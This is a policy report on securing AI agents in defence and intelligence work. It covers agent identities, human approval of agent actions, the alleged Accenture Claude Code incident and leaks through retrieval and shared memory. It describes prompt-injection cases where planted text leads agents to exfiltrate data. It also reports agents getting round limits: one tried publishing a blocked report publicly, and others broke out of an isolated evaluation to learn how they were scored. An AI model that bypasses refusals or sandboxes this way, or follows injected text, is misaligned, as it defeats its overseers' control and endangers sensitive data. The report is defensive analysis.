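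An agency can apply most of the NSA's remedies without waiting for a better standard. It can group software tools by the data they touch, with public data in one zone and CUI or national security information in another, and run its own servers for anything private. It can also filter outgoing connections to allow only listed addresses. Each tool should run in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer that contains only the files the tool needs. The server should check every request for unexpected contents or size, and treat one tool's output as untrusted when it becomes another's input. The NSA also recommends signing messages, giving them an expiry time, and logging every request with its exact details and the requester's identity. For routine maintenance, it advises choosing servers that are still supported, keeping a list of them, installing their patches, and scanning the network for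 unauthorised ones.

Signing stops an outsider from altering a message or resending an old one, but an agent misled by a document will still sign a harmful request. Sandboxes and data zones are more useful because they limit the harm whatever caused the request. The zones must cover agents as well as servers, since an agent connected to both a public server and a secret one can carry text between them.

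### The confused deputy

An attacker doesn't need to steal an agent's credentials if he can trick the agent into using them for him. This is known as the confused deputy problem, and it is much older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its notes on errors. Staff had given the compiler permission to write to its home directory because it kept statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. When a user who had no right to change those records named their file as the place for his notes, the compiler used its own permission to overwrite them.

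Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler acting for both the user and the company, with no way to show whose authority it was using at any moment. He also noticed that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became dangerous only when somebody gave it the extra permission. Similarly, an agent that has worked safely for months can become dangerous when an administrator connects it to one more system.

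His solution was to replace file names with capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for his own file, and can't give it one for the billing records because he doesn't have one.

Agents are harder to secure because the model can take its next action from anything it reads, as well as from its user. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) published in April 2026 with the NSA and other partners, gives a hypothetical example that requires no hacking. An organisation gives an agent wide access so that it can install patches on every machine. An employee outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because the organisation checked the agent's permissions but not who was making the request.

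### A borrowed login or a separate identity

The quickest way to set up an agent is to let it use the login of the person who installs it, often an administrator. The safer way is to give it its own identity and a credential for one task. The two arrangements might compare as follows when the task is correcting the date on the daily summary.

| | Agent with an administrator's login | Agent with its own identity |
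|---|---|---|
| Can read | All code on the network, the intelligence reports, staff files and stored passwords | The summary program's code and some invented reports for testing |
| Can change | Any program, including those in use, plus user accounts and the logs | Its own working copy of the code |
| Can send | Messages and files to anyone the administrator can reach | One proposed correction, to the developer who will review it |
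| Access lasts | Until somebody changes the password | One hour, or until the job ends |
| Name in the log | The administrator | The agent, the developer and the task |

If a comment in code tells an AI agent to copy intelligence reports to a shared folder, the agent can do it if its credential gives it access to the report store. An agent without that access may try, but the attempt will fail because the store will reject its credential.

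In the second arrangement, the agency gives each agent its own cryptographic key and lists it in a register of permitted agents. When a job starts, the agent uses the key to prove its identity to a central service, which issues a token stating what the agent may do, where and for how long. The ACSC wants systems to check permission at every request, because an attacker can exploit a decision that was right when the agent started but is now out of date. A thief who copies a one-hour token at a random moment has, on average, half an hour to use it. A short token lifetime does not protect against a document that misleads the agent while the token is valid. Only limiting the agent to a narrow task helps against such a document, and even then the agent could put a flaw into the code it proposes, so the developer still has to read the change carefully.

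The main objection is the work of defining permissions for each job. Pentagon staff made their 100,000 agents at a rate of roughly 7,000 a day, too fast for any security office to set each one's permissions by hand. Ready-made templates could help, such as one for agents that only answer questions from a fixed folder. There is also no settled standard to follow. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, opened a consultation in February on how organisations should identify and control agents. The consultation drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

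#### What a borrowed login does to the record

Suppose an administrator's agent uses his login, and the report store's log shows that the account opened 4,000 reports at two in the morning. An investigator can't tell whether the administrator, the agent or a thief with the password opened them. The administrator can't prove that he wasn't responsible, and he could blame the agent even if he was. Programs that detect unusual behaviour also work less well, because they learn what is normal from the combined activity of the person and the agent.

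The ACSC describes a purchasing agent with access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor component can alter contracts and approve payments, and the records look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step. A separate identity for the agent would show investigators which agent to examine but not why it acted, so the log also needs the user's request, the documents the agent read and each call it made. These logs are long and repetitive, and the guidance warns that investigators may struggle to find what matters in them. It also recommends preventing agents from writing to the logs, so that a misled agent can't erase the evidence.

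### The allied guidance on agents

*Careful adoption*, by agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, sorts the risks into five classes. The first is excessive privilege. Design and configuration risks include poorly vetted components and shared environments that let an intruder move from one agent to another. Behaviour risks come from the way a model pursues its goal, as when an agent told to keep a server running turns off security updates to avoid restarts. Structural risks come from linking agents together, because one agent may accept another's error or planted instruction as fact. Accountability risks arise when, for example, several agents have contributed to a wrong payment and nobody can establish which decision caused it.

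The ACSC and its partners advise organisations to start agents on small tasks and widen their access only as they prove reliable. They suggest using separate agents for reading and acting, forbidding agents to change their own privileges, and making them stop and ask a person when uncertain. They also suggest having agents check one another's work, but that advice is weaker than the rest because two agents built on the same model may be misled by the same planted sentence.

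The guidance says that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Yet it also says, at the start, that agents already support mission-critical work in defence. The Army's agent at Fort Campbell, which does a cyber team's work, is hard to call low-risk. The guidance doesn't list acceptable tasks, but it tells operators to grade each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility. A defence agency could sensibly read the limit as applying to each action separately, so that an agent could draft a firewall change but not install it.

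### When a person has to approve

The usual safeguard for riskier actions is to require a person's approval before the agent proceeds. The ACSC would require approval for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network, or deleting important records or any log. It adds that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

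*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working platform on which scientists use coding agents. The agents may read freely, but they need approval to submit a job or to write files outside the user's own project folders, partly because a change to the wrong settings file could alter the agent's own permissions. An intelligence agency would also need to limit what its agents read, because reading a secret report is often the first step in leaking it.

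Approval is only useful if the reviewer notices the bad request, and the available evidence suggests that most don't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the organisers replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An attacker who can steer an agent would therefore have a better chance of getting a harmful request approved late in a long session.

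Anthropic's automatic checker, a second model that reviews each action, stopped 89 per cent of the same commands. The human testers caught only six commands that the checker missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6 per cent, so adding a human reviewer would have made almost no difference. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was making the checker the default in its product. The testers also had little at stake, since they weren't working on their own projects. The checker still missed one dangerous command in nine, and Anthropic recommends human review of high-stakes changes to systems in use.

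Independent work supports the finding about people. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent approved some actions this way. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems did so more often than others for six of the seven kinds of action. Only 20 per cent of the whole sample logged or audited what their agents did. The sample isn't representative, and people may misjudge their own habits, but few have a reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

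Users sometimes approve harmful actions partly because the agent's requests don't show what those actions will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command without its effect on the files, with some reports falling into both groups. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

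Harm may also come from a combination of steps that each look innocent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into the report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, a request the user expects.

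The researchers showed such requests to 80 volunteers through four different screens. Volunteers approved 55 per cent of the unsafe actions when shown an ordinary approval request, 32.5 per cent when shown a full log of earlier steps, and 24 per cent when shown one sentence stating the combined effect, linked to the evidence. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance. Volunteers using the one-sentence screen took a median of 33 seconds per decision, about twice as long as with the ordinary request, and turned down slightly more legitimate requests. At that speed, 100 approvals would take 55 minutes. The sentence also depends on software that tracks where each file's contents came from. In a separate test, that software detected 89 per cent of the violations, and the reviewer gets no warning about those it misses.

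Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether setting rules in advance helps people block an agent's excessive actions. Each of the 113 participants, none with a software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day in which seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The share of excessive actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower in that group than among people who decided each case separately. The group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so most decisions came back to the users. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, they had approved 133. Military users may behave differently, but the result is a reason for security staff to set the "never" rules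 instead of leaving them to users.

Human approval therefore works best when it is used sparingly. An agency should block the actions an agent never needs, let it take harmless and reversible ones without approval, and require approval only for the few that are both necessary and hard to undo. Reviewers need to see what an action would do and have time to think about it. Glassman's description of a hurried Pentagon workforce suggests that many would not have that time.

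A refusal may not stop an agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents are built to look for another route when someone denies a request. At Anthropic, an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, apparently to find out how the evaluation was scored, according to the research group METR. No attacker was involved in either case, so an agency has to enforce an agent's limits outside the model.

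## Contractor-built platforms and contractors' own AI tools

Contractors build and run much of the software that defence and intelligence agencies use, so they often set the limits on an AI agent's accounts. An opponent who compromises a contractor can reach an AI tool without attacking the model, its vendor or the agency's staff. The opponent can change the code before delivery or use the administrator accounts with which the contractor maintains the platform. They can also steal controlled unclassified information (CUI) from the contractor's own computers, where the Pentagon's security staff are unlikely to detect the intrusion.

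Two cases at civilian agencies in 2026 show that this may take little skill. In May, Krebs on Security (2026) reported that a contractor for CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, had exposed cloud keys and plaintext passwords on GitHub in a folder named "Private-CISA". The folder's records showed that its administrator had switched off GitHub's default protection against publishing such secrets. In October, the FBI removed a contractor after an intrusion that may have exposed sensitive employee information. The bureau's cyber chief blamed the intrusion on the contractor's failure to install an available fix (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FBI removes Accenture contractor after missed security patch led to breach*).

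Agencies may not know how a contractor does its work. When ProPublica asked the Defense Information Systems Agency about Microsoft's digital escorts, a spokesperson replied, "Literally no one seems to know anything about this."

### The Accenture case

On 29 October 2026, Vittoria Elliott reported in WIRED that a contractor at the consulting company Accenture had connected a sensitive Pentagon system to a personal Claude Code account. The system holds controlled unclassified information (CUI), serves several intelligence agencies and runs on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for unclassified information.

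According to Constantin's (2026) summary, *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network*, the contractor gave the agent their own login so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. The login gave the agent administrative access and let it bypass the normal login controls. The agent wrote code and saved it into the system on the contractor's behalf. It needed the internet for this work, and while connected it appears to have sent the contractor's credentials, other passwords and a map of the network to an outside website.

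WIRED did not name the site but reported that NIST had flagged it as high risk. A flaw there could let attackers feed instructions to a coding agent and steal credentials. The agent ran for two months before anyone discovered it. TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* adds that, according to WIRED's sources, Accenture staff did not treat the matter as severe or urgent at the time, and the company did not at first report it to the government.

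Matt Triner, founder of the consultancy Hunter Strategy, said that a network map helps an attacker find the important machines and see how they connect. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, warned that individually unclassified details can reveal classified information when combined.

Accenture replied that the allegations had been "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations. It did not say who had investigated. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* points out that the company did not clarify whether it was denying that the connection and the transmission took place. The statement could mean that nothing happened, or that something happened that the company thinks broke no rule. The Pentagon told WIRED that it does not comment on the status of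 its networks.

| Claim | How well supported |
|---|---|
| A contractor linked a personal Claude Code account to the system, and the agent had administrative access for two months. | WIRED's unnamed sources say so. Accenture rejects the allegations in general terms. |
| The agent sent credentials and a network map to a risky site. | The same sources, and WIRED says only that it "appears" to have done so. |
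| Attackers used the site's flaw to steal the credentials. | No public evidence. |
| Someone entered SIPRNet or JWICS, or stole classified information. | No public evidence. |
| Accenture failed to report the incident at first. | Unnamed sources. Nobody has publicly established whether it had a duty to report. |

Other outlets have repeated the story, but they rely on WIRED's sources and don't corroborate them. TechRadar calls the leak of credentials "confirmed" but cites only WIRED. News coverage since October mentions no official inquiry or published finding. The most useful evidence would be NIPRNet logs and Anthropic's logs for the account, but neither NIPRNet's operator nor Anthropic has released any.

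IBTimes UK also cites a Reuters report that Accenture managed the platform in the FBI case. The FBI did not name the company, and nobody has shown a link between the two contractors.

### The controls that would have had to fail

If WIRED's sources are right, the first failure was the use of a personal account, because neither Accenture nor the Pentagon could set its permissions, read its history or close it. Claude Code also sends what it reads to a model on Anthropic's servers, so any CUI in the files it opened would have left the network even if the agent had never contacted the other site.

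The agent next had to get past the login. Pentagon staff normally sign in with a smart card and a PIN, which should stop a program from logging in with only a password. The published accounts don't explain how the agent got around this. Developers often create long-lasting access keys so that programs can work without a person present, and such a key would have let the agent in without a card or PIN. An agent with its own identity and only the permissions it needed could have written code without being able to administer the system.

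The contractor also connected the agent to a production environment, the live system that people use for their work. The agent could have written its code in a separate copy with invented data, which would have contained no CUI and few passwords worth stealing. A second person could then have read the code before anyone installed it in the live system. It isn't known whether anyone reviewed the code the agent saved.

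NIPRNet is heavily secured, but the agent apparently reached a site that a government institute had already flagged. A list of permitted addresses would have blocked that site and also stopped the agent altogether, because Claude Code cannot work without reaching Anthropic. This looks like the most valuable of the missing controls, since it works even when a contractor ignores the rules.

An unapproved agent went unnoticed for two months, which is a long time. Security staff could have looked for steady traffic to an AI company or for new cloud servers that nobody had requested.

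Once the agent was discovered, staff would have needed to cancel every password and key it could have read, not only the contractor's own, search the logs for anyone else using them, and examine two months of code. A source told WIRED that somebody might still be able to log in undetected. That danger lasts until the stolen credentials stop working, and nobody has said publicly whether the Pentagon or Accenture replaced them.

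### Code that later moves to classified networks

Developers often test a tool on NIPRNet before moving it to SIPRNet or JWICS, according to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says*. On NIPRNet they can download packages and look things up, which they can't do on an isolated network. Williams warned that code written by an agent on NIPRNet "could operate completely normally" and then do something malicious on SIPRNet.

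Such code would only need to detect where it was running, for example by checking the name of the network or looking for a file that exists only on classified machines. During testing on NIPRNet, the check would fail and the code would do its ordinary job. After the transfer, the check would succeed, and the code could delete or change records, or copy them to a place where more people on the network could read them.

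Tests on NIPRNet would therefore miss the malicious part. Staff are more likely to find it if they read the code and run it on an isolated test system that imitates the classified network. They should also know which lines an agent wrote and what the agent had read beforehand, because a hostile web page could have influenced what it wrote. Williams was describing a risk, and there is no public evidence that any code from the Accenture contractor's agent moved to a classified network.

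### The Army's battlefield prototype

In the Accenture case, the contractor allegedly added an unapproved tool to a working system. The US Army found different problems in a platform it had ordered, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). NGC2 connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, and gathers their data into a shared picture of the battlefield. In 2025 the Army gave Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, a $100 million contract for a prototype. Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies were partners. Anduril said it had the prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract.

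On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote an internal memo telling colleagues to treat it as "very high risk". *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) summarises the memo's main findings, which Breaking Defense first reported. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also hosted other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One of these had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities still needing assessment.

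Automatic scanners report many flaws that an attacker could never use, so the counts overstate the danger. The missing access controls and logs were more serious. A spy with one soldier's account could have read the whole system, and investigators would have had no record of the breach. Chiulli concluded that an opponent was likely to gain lasting, undetectable access.

The companies disputed the memo's relevance more than its findings. Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot" and said that it had dealt with the concerns during normal development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, but this does not address the complaints about the combined system or the other companies' applications. Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) quotes the most informative reply, from Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey. He said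 the solution was to turn on features that Anduril's Lattice software already had but that "were not part of that initial prototype", and he accused whoever leaked the memo of knowing this. His account supports Chiulli's description of the prototype but suggests that the faults were easy to fix.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, first described the memo as part of "triaging cybersecurity vulnerabilities", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). In early October he told Reuters that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. Collins (2025), summarising Breaking Defense, also reported that the Army had resolved the risks, which were in an earlier version. However, The Washington Times (2025) reported that in December 2025 Congress was considering a version of the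 defence act that would hold back half the programme's money until Congress had proof that the system worked.

By August 2026 NGC2 had grown to more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system, and security teams keep scanning it afterwards. The Army has turned away vendors that could not meet its requirements. During one recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically quarantined it while staff investigated. The officer who described the incident did not say whether staff found an intruder.

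These measures answer Chiulli's complaint about unassessed software. The officials quoted by Axios did not say whether the system now limits data by clearance or records what each user opens, so the public evidence that those problems were fixed is still mainly the assurances given in 2025. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* says that soldiers fought through simulated cyber and electronic attacks in a May 2026 exercise, but the Army published no results. It was confident enough to award Anduril a further contract in October, worth up to $1.8 billion over five years (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*).

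Fast development caused some of the platform's faults, but it probably also helped the developers fix them. An Army official who could refuse authorization examined an early version and recorded what was wrong with it, and the developers could change it within weeks. A slower programme might have found the same faults when thousands of soldiers already depended on the platform.

### Reporting within 72 hours

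Most Pentagon contractors that handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) work under DFARS 252.204-7012, a contract clause in the Pentagon's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. The clause requires them to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovery, keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days, and hand over any malicious software they isolate. Subcontractors that handle the same kind of information must also accept the clause.

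The reporting duty applies when an incident affects a contractor's system that holds protected defence information, the information on it, or the contractor's ability to provide support that the Pentagon has designated as operationally critical. The definition of an incident covers both a "compromise" and any "actual or potentially adverse effect" on a system or its information, so a contractor may have to report what its own employee's AI agent did even if no attacker was involved.

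Suppose an agent on a contractor's server sends CUI to an outside site on 1 March, and the contractor finds out on 1 May. Its report is due by 4 May. Taking two months to notice doesn't break this rule, although it may show that the contractor neglected other duties. The clause therefore does little to speed up detection, and a firm with poor logs may never discover that it had something to report.

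It is less clear whether the clause applied in the Accenture case. The clause covers systems that a contractor owns or that someone operates for it, but the agent reportedly ran on a Pentagon network. The answer depends on who operated the environment, whether the agent also put CUI on the contractor's own machine, and what else the contract required. Triner told WIRED that an incident like the one described would "absolutely" need reporting, but added that contractors may fear losing work if they disclose a breach. Accenture holds more than $3.5 billion in federal contracts, according to WIRED. A company in that position has a strong reason to interpret an unclear duty narrowly, so the Pentagon should state in each contract that contractors must report unapproved agents on its networks.

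### Certification and section 1513

The same clause requires contractors to protect CUI on their own systems by following a NIST standard with 110 requirements. For years the Pentagon mostly relied on contractors to assess themselves. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, gave itself 104 out of 110. A consultant later put its score at minus 142, on a scale that goes down to minus 203. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the government's claims.

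The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is meant to catch such gaps before the Pentagon awards a contract. At level 1, for less sensitive contract information, a firm checks itself against 15 basic requirements each year. At level 2, for CUI, it has to meet all 110, and most firms need an outside assessment every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most sensitive programmes, and government staff do the assessments. The Pentagon began putting CMMC into contracts on 10 November 2025. It scheduled outside assessments for level 2 to start a year later and full coverage for November 2028.

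The 110 requirements predate AI agents but fit them fairly well. A firm must limit access to authorised users and "processes acting on behalf of authorized users", which describes an agent well. It must also control connections to outside systems, block network traffic by default and keep logs. If it puts CUI in an outside cloud service, the clause requires that service to meet a federal security baseline, which rules out an ordinary personal AI account.

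However, the CMMC rule exempts federal systems that contractors operate for the government. If the environment in the Accenture case was such a system, certification would not have covered it, and the relevant check was the Pentagon's own authorization process. Assessors also visit only every three years, so they are unlikely to catch an employee who installs an AI agent soon after a visit.

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI. The framework covers AI that the Pentagon acquires, including source code, model weights and training data, and is aimed at companies that develop, deploy, store or host such systems. It must address insider threats, poisoned data, tampering and theft, and require the strongest protection for the most capable systems. Congress wanted the Pentagon to build on existing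 schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) and to put the requirements into contracts through the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS).

The act set a deadline of 16 June 2026 for a progress report to Congress, but none for the finished contract rules. As of December there is no clear public sign that the Pentagon has put the framework into contracts, and contractors have no duty under it until it does. Section 1513 covers a company that sells the Pentagon an AI model, but it may not cover a programmer who uses a personal agent to build an ordinary database, because the Pentagon didn't acquire the agent. The Pentagon could close this gap by making contractors list the AI tools their staff use on its work, as well as those they deliver.

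### What small firms pay

The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that an outside level 2 assessment would cost a small firm about $105,000 over three years, including its annual declarations. That is $35,000 a year, or 7 per cent of defence sales for a workshop that sells $500,000 a year and 0.07 per cent for a company that sells $50 million. The Pentagon left out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements because firms already had to meet them. A firm that never did will pay much more. Some firms will leave defence work, and the Pentagon will then depend more on the big contractors.

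Small firms still hold drawings and passwords that an opponent wants, and a platform with many suppliers gives him many chances to get them. If each of NGC2's 60 vendors independently had a 1 per cent chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be 45 per cent. Halving each vendor's risk through better security would reduce that to 26 per cent. Nobody has published evidence that certification achieves such a reduction, but the MORSECORP case is a good reason not to rely on what firms report about themselves.

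It is often cheaper to give fewer firms the data. A large contractor can let a small supplier view a drawing inside a secure online workspace instead of emailing a copy, although the supplier's computers may still need some protection. A firm in which five of 50 people need CUI can put those five on a separate system and have the assessor examine only that system. Adding section 1513's requirements to CMMC would be reasonable for a company that trains or hosts a targeting model, but a workshop that uses an approved assistant to write invoices would have to spend a lot of money for very little protection.

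### Whether bans drive AI use out of sight

A ban can reduce the use of a tool, or it can lead people to use it on personal accounts where nobody keeps logs. The Accenture case may be an example of the second outcome, but without exact dates nobody can tell whether the contractor was evading a ban. WIRED notes that the Pentagon bars its staff from using Claude, but the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal only in March, with a deadline in September, and the incident took place "earlier this year". A personal account with an administrator's login would have been a serious security breach either way.

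*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, found that almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, and 57 per cent had hidden their use of it. The survey did not test whether hidden use was more common under stricter employers, and few respondents would have worked on military networks. An agency could get better evidence from its own records by comparing traffic to AI services before and after a ban, though this would miss what contractors do on their own laptops at home.

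Convenience probably matters as much as the rule. Early NGC2 tablets required soldiers to type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Axios reported that commanders had the vendors redesign the login so that soldiers entered a password once and other checks ran in the background. Programmers are similarly less likely to bring their own agent if they have an approved one that meets their needs. On 1 December, Accenture Federal Services (2026) announced that it would give more than 5,000 developers and engineers access to Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection. Its press release does not connect this with WIRED's report. An approved model also needs the limits that the personal account lacked, or the same mistakes can happen again.

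The rules on Claude are confusing as well, since the Justice Department has said that contractors may still use it to write some national security software. A programmer who isn't sure whether a tool is allowed has a reason not to ask. An agency would learn more about unapproved use if it published a short list of permitted tools and let people report their own violations without punishment for a few weeks. It should block all other AI services on its networks, because a written ban cannot stop an AI agent that already has a working login.

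## Secrets leaking through prompts, retrieval and training

An AI tool can leak secrets even when nobody attacks it. Staff can type secrets into a service that the agency doesn't control. Inside the agency, the tool can show secrets to staff who lack the right clearance, either because it retrieved a document they shouldn't see or because the model learned the secrets in training.

### What staff type

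In the summer of 2025, the acting head of the US cyber agency CISA, Madhu Gottumukkala, uploaded government contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. Politico revealed this in January 2026. None of the files was classified, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026), but they were marked "for official use only", an older label for much of what the government now calls CUI. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, blocked ChatGPT for most of its staff, but Gottumukkala had asked for an exception soon after he arrived in May.

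Monitoring software raised several alerts in the first week of August alone, and senior DHS officials opened a review, whose conclusions are not public. CISA's spokeswoman, Marci McCarthy, replied that Gottumukkala "was granted permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place", that his use was "short-term and limited", and that he last used it in mid-July. Hansen notes in *CISA confirms acting director used ChatGPT under short term exception* that this conflicts with the reported dates of the alerts. Both accounts can be true only if the alerts came weeks after the uploads. The controls apparently detected the files but did not stop them from being uploaded.

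A week after the story broke, Senator Charles Grassley wrote to Gottumukkala asking for the files and the review. Grassley (2026) also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the documents. Once an agency has uploaded a file to a vendor, it can only ask the vendor to delete that copy. DHS later moved Gottumukkala to another post. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Names Nick Andersen Acting Director* quotes an official who praised his work and does not connect the move with the uploads.

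OpenAI may use what people type into the public version of ChatGPT to improve its models, so in principle ChatGPT could repeat a contract that someone pasted in to a stranger. That is unlikely for a document that appears in the training data only once. A more realistic danger is that an intruder at the vendor could read the stored copy. DHS has its own assistant, DHSChat, which keeps staff prompts on federal networks. For staff who also need an outside service, software on the agency's network can block any file that contains a marking such as "for official use only", but it won't recognise a sensitive paragraph pasted without the marking.

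### Checking access before the model reads

Even if an agency keeps prompts on its own network, an AI tool can still show staff material they are not permitted to see. Intelligence agencies divide their most sensitive material into compartments, each with its own list of permitted readers. A top-secret clearance does not give access to every compartment, so a tool that searches all of them for every user would bypass these restrictions.

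It is safest to check a user's clearances before retrieval. The software splits each document into short passages and stores each one with its classification level and compartment. When someone asks a question, ordinary code looks up their clearances and searches only the passages they may read, so the model never receives restricted text that it could repeat. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review, describes a finer version in which software removes the sensitive names or details and passes on the rest of the document. It also notes that these checks don't protect against hostile instructions in a document the user is allowed to read.

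Some tools instead let the model read everything, then check its answer before showing it to the user. By then the model has combined and paraphrased sentences from many documents, and the answer no longer carries their markings. A filter can search for a code name, but it can't detect that an ordinary date came from a spy's report. *Permit* (2026) warns that a model can recombine or infer hidden information, so redacting the final text may not prevent a leak. The secret is also already in the tool's logs, and a tool that can send messages may have sent it somewhere.

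Another idea is to have a language model enforce access rules. *ARBITER* (2025) tested an AI filter that did this based on each user's role, and it was 85 per cent accurate on synthetic data. At that rate, 1,000 decisions would include about 150 mistakes, some of them needless refusals and others leaks. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested whether models followed access rules when writing database queries, and found that longer and more complicated rules made every design less reliable. Intelligence agencies have long and complicated rules, which ordinary code applies the same way every time.

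### Two compartments and one question

Suppose the agency keeps its reports on the foreign naval base in two compartments, SLATE and HERON. SLATE holds intercepted dockyard messages, and HERON holds reports from a spy in the harbour office. The analyst has access only to SLATE, while her supervisor has access to both. The analyst asks when a certain submarine will leave.

A SLATE message shows that the dockyard has ordered fuel for this week. A HERON report gives the departure as Thursday at 4 a.m., a time that only three people in the harbour office know.

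| Arrangement | What the model reads | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|---|
| Check before retrieval | The SLATE message | The submarine may leave this week. |
| Check on the answer, which misses the secret | Both reports | The submarine will leave on Thursday at 4 a.m. |
| Check on the answer, which catches the secret | Both reports | A refusal, which tells her that a secret report on the departure exists. |
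| Check before retrieval, with a shared memory | The SLATE message and a note from her supervisor's session | The submarine will leave on Thursday at 4 a.m. |

If the exact time spreads and the foreign service hears of it, the service has three suspects.

The last row shows how stored memory can leak a secret despite a correct access check. Many assistants save notes from earlier conversations so that users needn't repeat themselves. The supervisor asked about the submarine on Monday, and the tool saved the departure time in a memory that the whole team shares. On Tuesday it correctly searched only SLATE for the analyst, but it also added the note, which had no label.

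To prevent this, the tool can give each note the combined restrictions of everything the model had read when it wrote the note. The supervisor's note would then carry both SLATE and HERON, and the tool would withhold it from the analyst. The tool should check the user's access again each time it uses a note, because people lose access when they change jobs. Once the model has read one HERON report in the supervisor's conversation, the tool treats even a harmless remark from that conversation as HERON material, so her staff get less help from the shared memory.

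A tool's answers may also reveal that a particular document is in its store. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists defences that hide such signals, but notes that protections for retrieval commonly make the tool slower, less useful or worse at finding information.

### Harmless facts that add up to a secret

An AI tool can reveal a secret even when every access check works. Imagine a supply clerk who has no access to military plans. He can read that a squadron has cancelled leave from the 14th, that an airfield has ordered extra fuel for the 15th, and that headquarters wants interpreters for one particular language. He asks the assistant what is unusual this month, and it combines the three facts and describes an operation he was not supposed to know about. Garrett Lee's question about which units will struggle over the next 60 days works the same way.

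People could always make such connections, but few had time to read thousands of records. US Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, let officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. Officials can't apply that rule in advance to a large store of records, because there are too many combinations to review. A thousand facts form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

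An agency can still list the combinations it knows to be dangerous, such as leave, fuel and language requests for the same unit, and have the software send a reviewer any answer that draws on every part of a listed combination. It can also limit how many collections a routine account may search at once. A patient insider could get round both controls by asking about one subject at a time and combining the answers himself, although his questions would be in the log.

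### When software decides what is secret

Access checks depend on correct labels. If somebody marks a HERON report as SLATE, the software will deliver it to the analyst as designed. It will also withhold a harmless weather report that somebody has marked as HERON, so she will never see it and the model will answer without it.

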